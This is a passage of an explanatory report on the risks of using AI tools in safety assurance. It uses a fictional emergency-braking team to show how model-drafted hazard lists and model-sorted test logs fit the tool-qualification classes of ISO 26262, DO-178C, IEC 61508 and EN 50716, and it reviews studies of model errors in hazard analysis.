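# Documenting the risks of using AI tools in safety assurance, certification and verification

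## How can an AI tool used in safety assurance lead to harm?

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system, such as a car, an aircraft, an infusion pump or a reactor, is acceptably safe. It starts with hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the system could hurt someone. From the hazards, engineers derive safety requirements that the design must meet. Verification is checking, by test, inspection or mathematical proof, that the finished system meets them. The engineers then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is the decision by a regulator or other competent body that the product meets its industry's rules.

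These activities inform one another. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes a loop in which engineers who discover a dangerous circumstance while writing the specification or the software report it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard and new requirements. The resulting hazard analyses, claims, evidence and decisions make up the assurance record, which is the basis for approving the system. In some industries the law requires part of this record. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence, and several refer to the operator's duty to produce and implement safety cases (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, 2026).

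An AI tool here means a language model or other machine-learning system that engineers use in their assurance work. *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes generative AI that might help with hazard analysis or a safety case from generative AI that might control safety-critical behaviour directly, for example by turning a passenger's spoken instructions into the movements of an autonomous car. A wrong output from an AI tool can cause harm only once people act on it, whereas under direct control it can become a wrong movement within seconds.

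A fictional team is developing automatic emergency braking for a car. Radar and a camera detect obstacles ahead, and software applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. The team uses a language model to write a first draft of the hazard list from a description of the function, and a safety engineer edits the draft. Months later, the team uses the model to sort thousands of test-drive logs into passes, failures and runs that do not count because the test itself went wrong. No part of the model goes into the car. Both uses of the model have counterparts in practice.

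### What engineers use the tools for

Researchers have tried language models on most of the standard forms of hazard analysis. For road vehicles, the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a function can malfunction, identify the driving situations in which each would matter, and rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could cope. This is the braking team's first task, and *SAFARI* (2026) is an industrial benchmark for language-model help with it. Process plants more often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers what would happen if each flow or signal were absent, excessive or reversed. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, prompted a model through such a study for a portable water production system and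 had experts on the system review the output. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared model-written hazard analyses, and the safety goals and requirements that follow from them, with the work of experienced engineers.

AI has also been applied to two older techniques. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table of how each part or step can fail, what the effect would be and how the failure would be detected. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026) describes a method in which a general-purpose model extracts the components and signals from an architecture diagram and proposes failure modes, causes and risk estimates, which a person then validates. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Fault Tree Analysis Generation Using Generative Artificial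 Intelligence* tries to generate one for a malfunctioning lidar, the laser sensor that many automated vehicles carry. Beyond vehicles, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which is about medical devices, cites trials on machinery and radiotherapy.

Safety-case tasks come later in the process. In a literature review written for NASA, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works that combined language models with safety or assurance cases. Seven proposed using a model to write all or part of an argument. Six proposed using it to suggest defeaters, which are doubts or counter-arguments that would undermine a claim if they were true. Four proposed using it to translate parts of the argument into a formal notation that other software can analyse. More recent work, such as *LLMs as Judges* (2025),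 uses the model to review a finished case.

AI also has uses in verification. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety practitioners, plans to hold a seminar called *AI in a Safety Workflow* on 29 October 2026. In his abstract for it, Leif Driebold of the test-tool maker BTC Embedded Systems describes AI that writes requirements, code and test cases, and proposes that the final verdict on all of them still come from conventional deterministic checks. Business Reporter's *AI in safety-critical engineering* covered a panel whose speakers also mentioned using AI to spot anomalies in performance data, which is close to what the braking team does with its logs. The speakers wanted human experts to do any further analysis.

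The largest AI-generated documents so far come from the nuclear industry. In *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines*, the US Department of Energy describes a demonstration in which an AI tool from the company Everstar converted a reactor's safety analysis into licensing documents for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the tool produced a 208-page chapter in about a day. The department estimates that this usually takes a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News adds that one of the department's near-term priorities is a dedicated tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies, so AI drafting has evidently developed faster than the means of checking the drafts.

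### How practitioners see it

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety engineers work this way, but the profession is clearly interested. The symposium programme of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2026) states that system safety must evolve to make best use of AI in both developing and assuring systems. At the Club's workshop *How to Make the Most of AI* (2026) in June, delegates could practise a hazard analysis of a fictitious rail inspection drone and build a technical description for a safety document in stages.

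Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), a vendor's online survey of 403 people, covers engineers in general. It reports that 89% verify every AI result, 6% trust the results without hesitation and 5% do not trust them at all. Most (71%) use AI to save time, and only 9% think it makes their work more accurate. The 89% is self-reported and does not measure how thoroughly respondents verified the results. R&D World reports from the same survey that nearly 20% called their employer's AI policy a grey area. In a safety team, an unclear policy could mean that people sign an assurance record without knowing that a model produced some of it.

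*Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 30 interviews and finds that near-term gains cluster around structured, repetitive work and the synthesis of large amounts of data. Log sorting fits that description well, but hazard identification fits it less well because its value lies in finding hazards that nobody has written down yet. Even so, vendors and consultants promise a lot. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some claim AI cuts certification effort by 60 to 80 percent.

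Safety specialists' impressions are mixed, and mostly informal. At a London seminar in June 2025, recorded in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *How Safety Culture has to Change with AI* (2025), the human-factors consultant Michael Wright showed an essay on safety culture written by Microsoft's Copilot. He and the audience judged it about 70% right, but Wright worried about how anyone would establish which 70%. Ben Fulford of the consultancy BMT spoke the same day about the risk of not using AI. He described a systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback among human and machine controllers. Experts and a model together did better than either alone, though the seminar report gives no figures. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, count both over-reliance on the tools and unwarranted rejection of them as risks. O'Neil, Lock and colleagues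 (2025) studied practitioners in Britain and the United States for *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner's Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes*. They write that early adoption has met numerous obstacles, and they hope to motivate safety engineers to learn enough to judge proposals for themselves.

### From the tool's output to an accident

Suppose the braking team's model drafts a sensible hazard list. The list covers braking too late, not braking at all, and braking hard when nothing is in the way. It leaves out hard braking while the car tows a trailer, when the trailer can push the rear of the car sideways. This omission can lead to an injury in six steps.

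1. The model produces the list, without the trailer case.
2. A safety engineer reads it, corrects two entries that look wrong, and accepts the rest.
3. The list goes into the assurance record, and the safety case now claims that the team has identified the foreseeable hazards.
4. The designers derive their requirements from the list. No requirement mentions trailers, so the software brakes in the same way with or without one, and nobody plans a trailer test.
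5. The car passes every test in the plan, the assessor accepts the safety case, and the manufacturer puts the car on sale.
6. On a wet road the system reacts to an obstacle that is not there, and a car with a caravan behind it jackknifes.

The model plays no part after the first step. Engineers make every later decision in good faith, each based on the one before. Harm can also occur long after the first step. Siddique notes that incidents often reveal novel failure modes years after the design is final.

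Because people stand between an AI tool and the product, a safety engineer may reasonably ask what is new about the risk. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that little is. Safety-critical industries already let engineers use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the output within an approved process, and the paper places language models that help with drafting in the same category. This argument depends entirely on that verification. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) applied STPA to the use of language models in safety-critical work and found key risks in the interaction between people and the tool as well as in the tool's own behaviour. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis oneself, and that we do not know how well people supervise models.

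Risk analysts have terms for the parts of such a chain. A hazard is a condition or activity that can lead to harm. Unwanted braking is a hazard of the car, and the team tracks it in the hazard log, a register of each hazard with its causes, the measures against it and its current status. The assurance work has its own hazard, which is the team's reliance on an AI tool's output as grounds for safety claims. The top event is the moment the team loses control of that hazard. This happens at step 3, when the team accepts a false, incomplete or unsupported safety claim into the assurance record. A cause is anything that could by itself bring about the top event, such as the gap in the model's draft. A preventive control is a measure that stops a cause from producing the top event, such as having a second engineer write a hazard list without seeing the model's. A recovery control stops or limits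 the harm after the top event. Examples would be a test driver hitching up a trailer although the plan does not ask for it, or a recall after the first reports of trouble.

### Errors the tool introduces and errors it misses

The braking team's two uses of the model can go wrong in different ways. The model can introduce an error when it drafts the hazard list, or miss an existing one when it sorts the logs. For example, if a car braked too late on the test track and the model files that log under "passed", the engineers may never learn of the failure. An engineer can look for an introduced error in the model's output, but finding a missed one requires going back to the material the tool was meant to process.

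An introduced error can be a false statement or an omission. Suppose that, according to the draft list, the driver can always cancel unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, but according to the specification, the software ignores the accelerator for the first half-second. A reviewer who compares the two documents will find the contradiction. An omission, such as the missing trailer case, is harder to catch because every line on the list may be correct, and the reviewer has to think of the trailer unprompted. Verification does not help much either, because it checks the car against its requirements, and nobody wrote a requirement for the unlisted hazard.

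Siddique puts this into a formula. Let *S* be the complete set of safety-critical issues in a system. The quality of an analysis is then the share of them that it identifies:

*Q* = |*S*<sub>identified</sub>| / |*S*|

A team can count the issues on its list, but it cannot know the total before the product is in use, so it cannot tell a list that covers 95% of the issues from one that covers 60%. This is just as true of a list that people wrote unaided. However, according to Siddique, people search less hard for missing issues when a model has drafted the list. The draft suggests what kind of thing counts as a hazard, which makes other kinds harder to think of. Reviewers also put more effort into checking the listed items, a bounded job with visible progress, than into the open-ended search for missing ones. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70 percent of a reviewer's effort, though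 this figure is not a measurement. An engineer who does think of something extra may doubt it because the model did not list it. Siddique's account relies on general research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to search less for what it missed.

Human review becomes less reliable as outputs get longer. In his abstract for the October 2026 seminar, Fulford recalls that a language model at first got about 80% of a HAZOP right, by his reckoning, and that an engineer could sensibly check every line. His newer tool produces thousands of lines in minutes. He considers them accurate, but writes that nobody can properly review them all and that asking people to do so turns oversight into theatre. The argument that qualified people verify the output is weakest for outputs of this length, and it is not strong against omissions even when outputs are short.

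The same difficulty arises in log sorting. Suppose the model sorts 5,000 logs and marks 100 as failures. The engineers read those 100, so they catch any false alarms and lose a few minutes on each. If five real failures are among the other 4,900 logs and the team spot-checks 50 of these at random, it has about a one in twenty chance of finding any of them.

Alexander raises a further problem, which would remain even if the tool's output had no errors. Hazard analysis is valuable because the people who do it learn about their system, and the hazard list is more or less a by-product. Nobody can judge from the list alone how much they learned. The braking team could have a complete list but no engineer who had worked through the trailer case herself and so would think of it again when the supplier changes the brakes.

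## How much scrutiny does a given use of an AI tool need?

The braking team also uses its language model to tidy up the minutes of meetings. This use is very unlikely to hurt anyone, so documenting it as thoroughly as the hazard list or the log sorting would waste effort. Safety standards have long had schemes for deciding how much scrutiny a tool needs, because compilers, simulators and test programs can be wrong too. These schemes sort tools into classes, and the class determines how much tool qualification a team must provide. Tool qualification is the evidence a standard requires before engineers may rely on a tool's output with less checking or none.

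### Road vehicles: impact and detection

Part 8 of ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) has a clause on software tools. The clause applies when a task required by the standard depends on the tool working correctly and nobody verifies the relevant output within the same step. The team records the tool's version, configuration, operating environment and intended use, then judges that use on two scales.

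Tool impact (TI) classifies a use by what a malfunction of the tool could do. A use is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor leave an existing error undetected. Every other use is TI2.

Tool error detection (TD) rates confidence that the process will prevent the malfunction or detect the wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else, typically cases in which the error would be found only by chance. The check may be a later review or test, a second tool that does the same job, or a plausibility check inside the tool. A team that is unsure about either value should choose the more cautious one.

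The two values together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher level means that the team needs more evidence about the tool. At TCL1 it writes down its reasoning and can stop there. At TCL2 and TCL3 it must qualify the tool, and Part 8 lists four methods:

- increased confidence from use, which relies on records of earlier use for the same purpose under comparable conditions, including any malfunctions
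- evaluation of the process by which the supplier developed the tool
- validation of the tool, in which the team tests it against specified requirements and analyses any malfunctions
- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard

The preferred method depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a rating from A to D (the strictest) set by the hazard analysis. At TCL3, the standard highly recommends confidence from use and evaluation of the tool's development process for ASIL A and B, and validation and development to a safety standard for ASIL C and D. At TCL2, the first two methods are preferred for ASIL A to C, and the other two only for ASIL D.

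The braking team has a circular dependency if the model also drafts the severity ratings. If one rating is too low, the ASIL may also come out too low, and the team will then hold the model to a lower standard of evidence.

### Classifying the braking team's two uses

The log sorter can file a real failure under "passed" and leave an existing error undetected, so it gets TI2. Its TD value depends on what the team does with the sorted logs. Suppose an ordinary, non-AI script recalculates the impact speed from every log the model marked as passed and compares it with the permitted limit, and engineers read every log the model marked as failed or as not counting. These checks cover all three categories, so the team can argue for TD1, which gives TCL1. That argument relies heavily on the script, which therefore needs its own classification, but the script does the same thing every time and is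 much easier to validate than the model.

A change in the log format then breaks the script. The project is behind schedule, so the manager decides to go on without the script. Engineers now read only the 100 logs marked as failures and a random 50 of the other 4,900, so they will very probably miss all five real failures in the earlier example. This is TD3, so the use moves from TCL1 to TCL3, although the model has not changed.

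Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare individual failures, even with a larger sample. The engineers would have to read about 2,200 logs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five failures, and about 4,850, nearly all the logs, to have the same chance of finding all five. Random sampling is still a reasonable way to estimate how often the model goes wrong.

The hazard list also gets TI2, because a missing hazard leads to a missing requirement. ISO 26262 already requires reviews of the hazard analysis, including one by someone with a degree of independence from the project. A team could plausibly cite these reviews to claim TD1 for false statements in the draft, but the case is weak for omissions, which are harder for a reviewer to spot. The team has to classify the use by the error it is least likely to catch. If the only check is a review of the draft, TD3 seems right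 to me by the standard's logic.

For a stronger check, a second engineer can write a hazard list without seeing the draft, and the team can merge the two lists. A hazard is then left out only if the model and the second engineer both miss it. This supports TD2, though both might still overlook trailers.

| Use | Check on the output | TI | TD | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting logs | Script rechecks passes; engineers read the rest | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
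| Sorting logs | Engineers read failures and 50 other logs | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Drafting the hazard list | Second engineer's separate list | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Drafting the hazard list | Review of the draft only | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Tidying minutes | None | TI1 | Any | TCL1 |

Another assessor could defend different TD values, because the standard sets no numerical boundary between high and medium confidence. Even the minutes would no longer be TI1 if someone used them as the record of a safety decision.

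### Aircraft: what the team stops doing

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The companion document DO-330 sets out what qualification involves. The American body RTCA wrote both documents and issued them in December 2011.

DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as code generators, because they could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, such as a program that compares test results with expected results. Criterion 2 covers verification tools whose results the applicant also uses to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development work. For example, the applicant might skip certain tests because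 a code analyser found no errors.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Software level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
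| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the user states what the tool has to do and shows that it does so in their own environment, largely without evidence from the supplier. From TQL-4 upwards, the qualification evidence also covers how the supplier specified and built the tool.

If the braking team made avionics, its log sorter would meet criterion 3 and need TQL-5. If the team then argued that the sorter finds failures so reliably that engineers no longer need to review the test procedures, the sorter would meet criterion 2 and, for level A or B software, need TQL-4. Moving to TQL-4 would be hard with a commercial language model, because the team probably could not get the required development evidence.

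### Industrial systems and railways: what the tool produces

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industry standards derive from it. Its second edition (2010) puts offline support tools, which cannot influence the safety system while it runs, into three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code or its data. Text editors are an example, as are requirements tools that generate no code.
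- T2 tools support testing or verification. Their errors can leave a defect hidden but cannot create one in the executable software.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. A compiler is the standard example.

For T2 and T3 tools, the team needs documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour, and must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For T3 tools, the team also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation, from a history of successful use, validation or both.

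The log sorter remains a T2 tool when the manager drops the script, even though the assessment of reliance should change. If a team recorded only the class, its paperwork would not show that a check had been removed. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, the level itself would rise.

Railways use the same three classes. The current European standard for railway software, EN 50716, came out in November 2023 and replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657 (Genorma, *EN 50716:2023*, 2023). *From EN 50128 to EN 50716*, an article by the test-tool vendor QA Systems, quotes a clause that requires teams to justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools for software at safety integrity levels 1 to 4.

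The European committee for railway electronics has since drafted an amendment on AI, and its members had until 26 June 2026 to comment. According to a note in the sample of the draft in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, AI techniques can occur in tools of all three classes. The draft also states that EN 50716's table of software techniques, which includes AI, is for the architecture of software that runs on the railway and does not apply directly to support tools. Some readers had taken the table's ratings to apply to tools.

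The draft lists comparing test results with expected results among its examples of generative AI, and this is close to what the log sorter does. The draft adds no technical requirements, so a railway team that uses a model this way has the same obligations as one that uses a conventional test tool.

### Where hazard analysis fits badly

These schemes were developed for tools that make or test software. A tool that drafts hazard lists does neither, and the four standards differ on how to treat it.

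IEC 61508 can be read in three ways for a tool that drafts hazard lists. The tool could belong in T1, which would require almost nothing of the team, because it resembles the standard's T1 examples, which include requirements tools that generate no code. It could also belong in T3, because the hazard list leads to the requirements and the requirements lead to the code, so the draft contributes indirectly to the code. Or the classes may not apply, because they cover tools for the software lifecycle and hazard analysis comes before it. EN 50716 has the same difficulty because it also starts from requirements that the system engineers have already set.

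DO-178C is clearer but less helpful, because none of its three criteria for tool qualification applies. The draft does not become part of the airborne software, and the tool does not verify that software. Aircraft hazard assessment is covered by separate guidance, ARP4761A, which is outside the scheme of tool qualification levels.

ISO 26262 fits best because its definition of tool impact refers to errors in the safety-related product rather than in code, and because it requires a hazard analysis. The word "malfunction" is still a problem, however. A compiler malfunctions when it departs from the definition of the programming language. A language model that leaves out the trailer case has not departed from any specification, because nobody can specify the complete list of hazards in advance. The wording therefore allows a team to argue that no malfunction has occurred, though this would be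 a bad argument because the effect on the car is the same.

A mistake in the hazard list can affect every later stage of the project. Yet three of the four standards, read literally, require little or no scrutiny of the drafting tool, because they put it in the lowest class or outside the scheme. A team in any industry that wants its documentation to reflect the risk can apply ISO 26262's two questions to the tool and treat any wrong or missing hazard as a malfunction.

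### What a language model does to each qualification method

Suppose the braking team has lost its script, the log sorter is at TCL3, and unwanted braking is rated ASIL C. The team now has to choose a qualification method. This is difficult with a commercial language model because the output can vary from run to run, and the supplier can update the model without notice and seldom documents its development process in the detail a safety assessor would want.

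Silent updates do the most to weaken an argument based on confidence from use. ISO 26262 allows the argument only for the tool version on which the record was built. If the supplier replaces the model behind the same product name, the record no longer applies, and the team may not know it. Staying on one version helps where the supplier allows it. The record is weaker still if the tool's output varies, because a correct answer last month does not guarantee a correct answer to the same question today. The hazard-list drafter's record is also incomplete, because users can report only the omissions they noticed.

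To evaluate the development process, the team would have to know how the supplier specified, built, tested and changed the model, including what data it used for training. A fixed version of the model does not provide this information. The slides *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) list the AI's training among the open concerns about qualifying such tools, along with whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives and explain how it reached a result. Charrier works for the embedded-software company Wind River and presented the slides at a workshop of ELISA, an open-source project on Linux in safety applications.

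Developing an AI tool to a safety standard is harder still. Engineers following such a standard are expected to break requirements down into components and trace each component back to its requirement. According to the draft railway amendment, machine learning does not fit this pattern because a model learns its behaviour from data, so no trail links components to requirements, and it is hard to show how much of the behaviour the tests have covered. The passage is about AI inside the product, but a model used as a tool has the same structure.

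Validation is the most promising method for the log sorter. The team can write down what the sorter has to do, collect logs that engineers have already judged, and count the errors. Because the output varies, a single successful run is weak evidence, and the team needs to estimate the error rate and its uncertainty. A common rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the sorter catches all of 300 known failures, the team can therefore claim a miss rate below roughly 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 known failures, far more than its test drives have produced.

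Even this figure holds only if the 300 failures resemble future ones and the team keeps the same model, settings and prompt. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes how small changes in the wording of a prompt can cause large and unexpected changes in the output. A change of prompt should therefore count as a change of tool. Setting the model to give its most probable answer each time may reduce the variation, but the model can still repeat the same error.

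The hazard-list drafter is hard to validate because no one knows the full set of hazards. The team can usefully test whether the model finds the hazards on an old project's list, but this shows only that it can match what people found before. The model may also have seen similar lists in training, in which case the test would overstate its ability.

The obstacles are much the same in the other standards. TQL-5 depends on the user's own tests, so it raises the validation questions just described. TQL-4 and above also need evidence from the supplier. Under IEC 61508, the log sorter fails an earlier requirement because a supplier's user guide does not clearly define how a language model will behave on a given log.

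Charrier concludes that AI tools need a human in the loop until the qualification standard is updated. Under ISO 26262, the braking team's realistic option is therefore to repair the script and return to TCL1. Because qualification is so difficult, teams have a strong incentive to claim good error detection, and assessors should examine that claim most closely. Siddique goes further, considering qualification under ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 insufficient for AI-assisted safety analysis because it does not address how the tool influences its users. He proposes qualifying the workflow instead.

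### The draft standard on AI tools

An international specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1: Requirements*), may fill part of the gap. Its project entry in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, gives its scope as AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions. Log sorting belongs to the last group. Hazard identification is less clearly part of it, since it comes before there is a safety function to design.

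The specification is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI specialists and functional-safety specialists is writing the series. Its forerunner, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements.

Annex C of Part 1 is the section relevant to AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from the June workshop, describes the annex's subject as the classification and qualification of AI tools. Siddique credits the annex with addressing tool qualification but objects that it does not explain how a tool's output narrows its users' thinking. If he is right, the annex may help the braking team more with its log sorter than with its hazard list.

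The specification was still a draft in June 2026. The notice for a webinar that month, Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), warned that the content could change. It listed only uses in products and plants, such as robots that make decisions and systems that classify objects, so engineers' own tools do not seem to be the main focus. Until ISO publishes the text, a team can cite Annex C as a sign of where standards are heading but cannot claim to comply with it.

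### Quick screening with autonomy and impact

A full tool classification takes time, and a company may have dozens of uses to classify. Otten and colleagues at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe offer a quicker method for language models in systems engineering. Their LLM Risk Assessment Framework rates each use by how independently the model works and how much damage a wrong output could do.

Autonomy has four levels, which the framework models on the levels of driving automation:

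- At level 0 (assisted), the model improves what the user has written and stays within the context the user gave it.
- At level 1 (guided), it offers ideas of its own, and the user must approve each one.
- At level 2 (supervised), it carries out a defined task, such as generating a set of requirements, while people monitor it and step in when necessary.
- At level 3 (fully automated), people use the output without further supervision.

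Impact is low if the consequences are minimal or reversible, and medium if a mistake can spread into later steps and indirectly affect cost, quality or safety. It is high if the model directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or handles sensitive or compliance-related data. A matrix combines the two ratings into minimal, low, medium or high risk. Minimal-risk uses need only normal quality management and a person to check that the output is plausible. Medium-risk uses need explicit validation before deployment, and high-risk uses need comprehensive validation, a fallback and an assurance process similar to a safety case.

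In one worked example, a requirements checker looks for incomplete, inconsistent or unclear requirements and proposes new wording, and an engineer approves every change. The framework rates this as level 1 with medium impact, which makes it low risk. Otten and colleagues reason that the engineer remains in charge and will notice deviations immediately. This is true of the changes the checker proposes, but not of a faulty requirement it fails to flag, because the engineer then receives no proposal to approve. Under ISO 26262, the same checker would be rated TI2, and the team would have to say how it would detect missed faults.

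The braking team's log sorter is easier to classify than the hazard list. Once the script is gone, nobody looks at most of the logs marked as passed, which amounts to level 3. The framework also lists direct effects on verification results as a feature of high-risk uses. For the hazard list, an engineer edits the draft, which suggests level 1, but the model produces a whole work product by itself, which suggests level 2. The list's impact could be medium, because it affects the car through later steps, or high, because an omission can lead to an injury. Level 1 with medium impact gives low risk, but the framework's examples of medium risk include automated requirement generation, which is a very similar task.

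The framework's matrix also leaves out the amount of use. Otten and colleagues compare impact to severity in ISO 26262 and autonomy to controllability, and suggest that exposure corresponds to how often and how widely people use the model. Because the matrix omits exposure, a model that drafts one hazard list gets the same rating as one that drafts every hazard list in the company. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs validation and does not measure how mature an application is. It seems most useful as a first pass, after which the team asks the ISO 26262 question about error detection for every use above minimal risk.

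### Choosing tasks where errors are cheap

A team can also reduce the scrutiny needed by choosing suitable tasks for the AI tool. *Balancing the Risks and Benefits of Using Large Language Models to Support Assurance Case Development* addresses this choice for safety cases. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) recommends two tasks in which the model supports an existing method without replacing it: suggesting defeaters (doubts that would undermine a claim) and change-impact assessment (working out which parts of a safety case a change to the system affects).

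The argument for using a model to generate defeaters is that its errors are fairly harmless. If the model invents a doubt, engineers are overly cautious and spend time on a problem that does not exist. If it invented supporting evidence, they might accept an unsafe system. Viger illustrates this with a model's claim that automated braking is safe at night because the car has infrared sensors, when it has none. But the argument covers only the doubts that the model raises, and a team could still see a long list of sensible doubts and conclude that it had thought of everything.

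Using AI for change-impact assessment is attractive because the manual work is expensive and prone to error. A safety case can contain thousands of connected statements, mostly in ordinary language, and a small change to the system may affect statements in distant parts of it. In Viger's procedure, engineers give the model the background, describe the change and state what the updated safety case should achieve. The model then lists the affected statements with reasons, and the engineers revise the safety case themselves. The method is quick, suits many kinds of change, and does not require the team to formalise the safety case or maintain links between its parts. Its assessment of whether a change matters can also take into account what a statement means.

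Suppose the braking team's supplier changes the brakes. The model lists the claims about stopping distance and an irrelevant one about cleaning the camera. It omits a claim about how early the software must recognise a pedestrian, even though that claim assumes the old brakes' response time. The irrelevant entry wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but the omission leaves an outdated claim in the assurance record, which is the top event.

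Viger names both errors as risks. In his preliminary results, the models did well on easy, tightly constrained updates, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another or making typographical changes. A brake change is much less constrained than these, and tests on a wider range of changes were still under way in May 2025.

The recommendation therefore depends on the engineers still doing their own assessment. If they list the affected claims before consulting the model, an omission by the model leaves them no worse off, and they can argue for TD1. If they start from the model's list and only check its entries, the same use of the model is rated TD3 and needs qualification at TCL3.

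## What errors have studies of AI-assisted safety analysis found?

A team documenting the risk of an AI tool has to list what could put a bad claim into the assurance record and judge how likely each cause is. Published studies help a good deal with identifying causes but much less with judging their likelihood, because most tested a since-replaced model on one small system, and because they counted different things. In one early experiment, 64% of a model's answers were partly useful and 59% were partly wrong, so the tool could look helpful or dangerous depending on which figure a reader chose.

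### Early experiments with ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, a written description of a water heater and asked it about unsafe control actions. In STPA, an unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard under some circumstances, and analysts look for these commands using guide phrases such as "not provided", "too early" and "stopped too soon". One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90°C. They asked 78 questions about three versions of the heater, then classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

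Fifty of ChatGPT's answers contained something correct and useful, 46 contained something incorrect, and at least 18 contained both. Incorrect text rose from 11% of the words for the simplest version of the water heater to 17% for the middle one and 36% for the most complex, which was still only a tank with a few valves and a heat exchanger. One answer stated that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water, although the incoming water cools the tank.

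The analysts supplied every question, so the experiment measured false statements but could not show which hazards ChatGPT would have left out. Diemert and Weber also noticed that reading a faulty explanation sometimes led them to an insight of their own. However, both were experienced analysts examining the answers closely, and their figures do not show what would happen with a reader in a hurry.

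Results were worse when ChatGPT had to propose the hazards itself. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describes a trial in which the user uploaded the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the proposed hazards complied with the handbook. STPA treats a hazard as a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, but ChatGPT listed component faults, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system. The equivalent for the braking team would be a list that includes "radar failure" but not "the car brakes hard with nothing in the way". Such a list draws engineers' attention away from accidents in which no part is broken.

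Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyse the safety of an automatic emergency braking system and a system that manages electricity demand. They tested three ways of working, from a single short instruction at the start to a continuing exchange between experts and ChatGPT, and compared the results with analyses that human experts had already published. ChatGPT alone was inadequate because its output was unreliable, but closer collaboration seemed able to produce better analyses than experts alone.

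The value of that second result depends on the quality of the published analyses. For the braking command, the expert analysis listed four unsafe control actions, all general, such as braking too late. A model could easily extend this list with items an experienced brake engineer already knows. Qi and colleagues also tried prompts written specifically for STPA, which made ChatGPT's output more relevant but tended to make it more conservative and less comprehensive. A team that refines its prompt until every line looks sensible may therefore end up with more omissions.

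Charalampidou and colleagues tested the next generation, ChatGPT-4, on the same kind of task. An expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions it produced.

### Plausible worksheets with invalid scenarios

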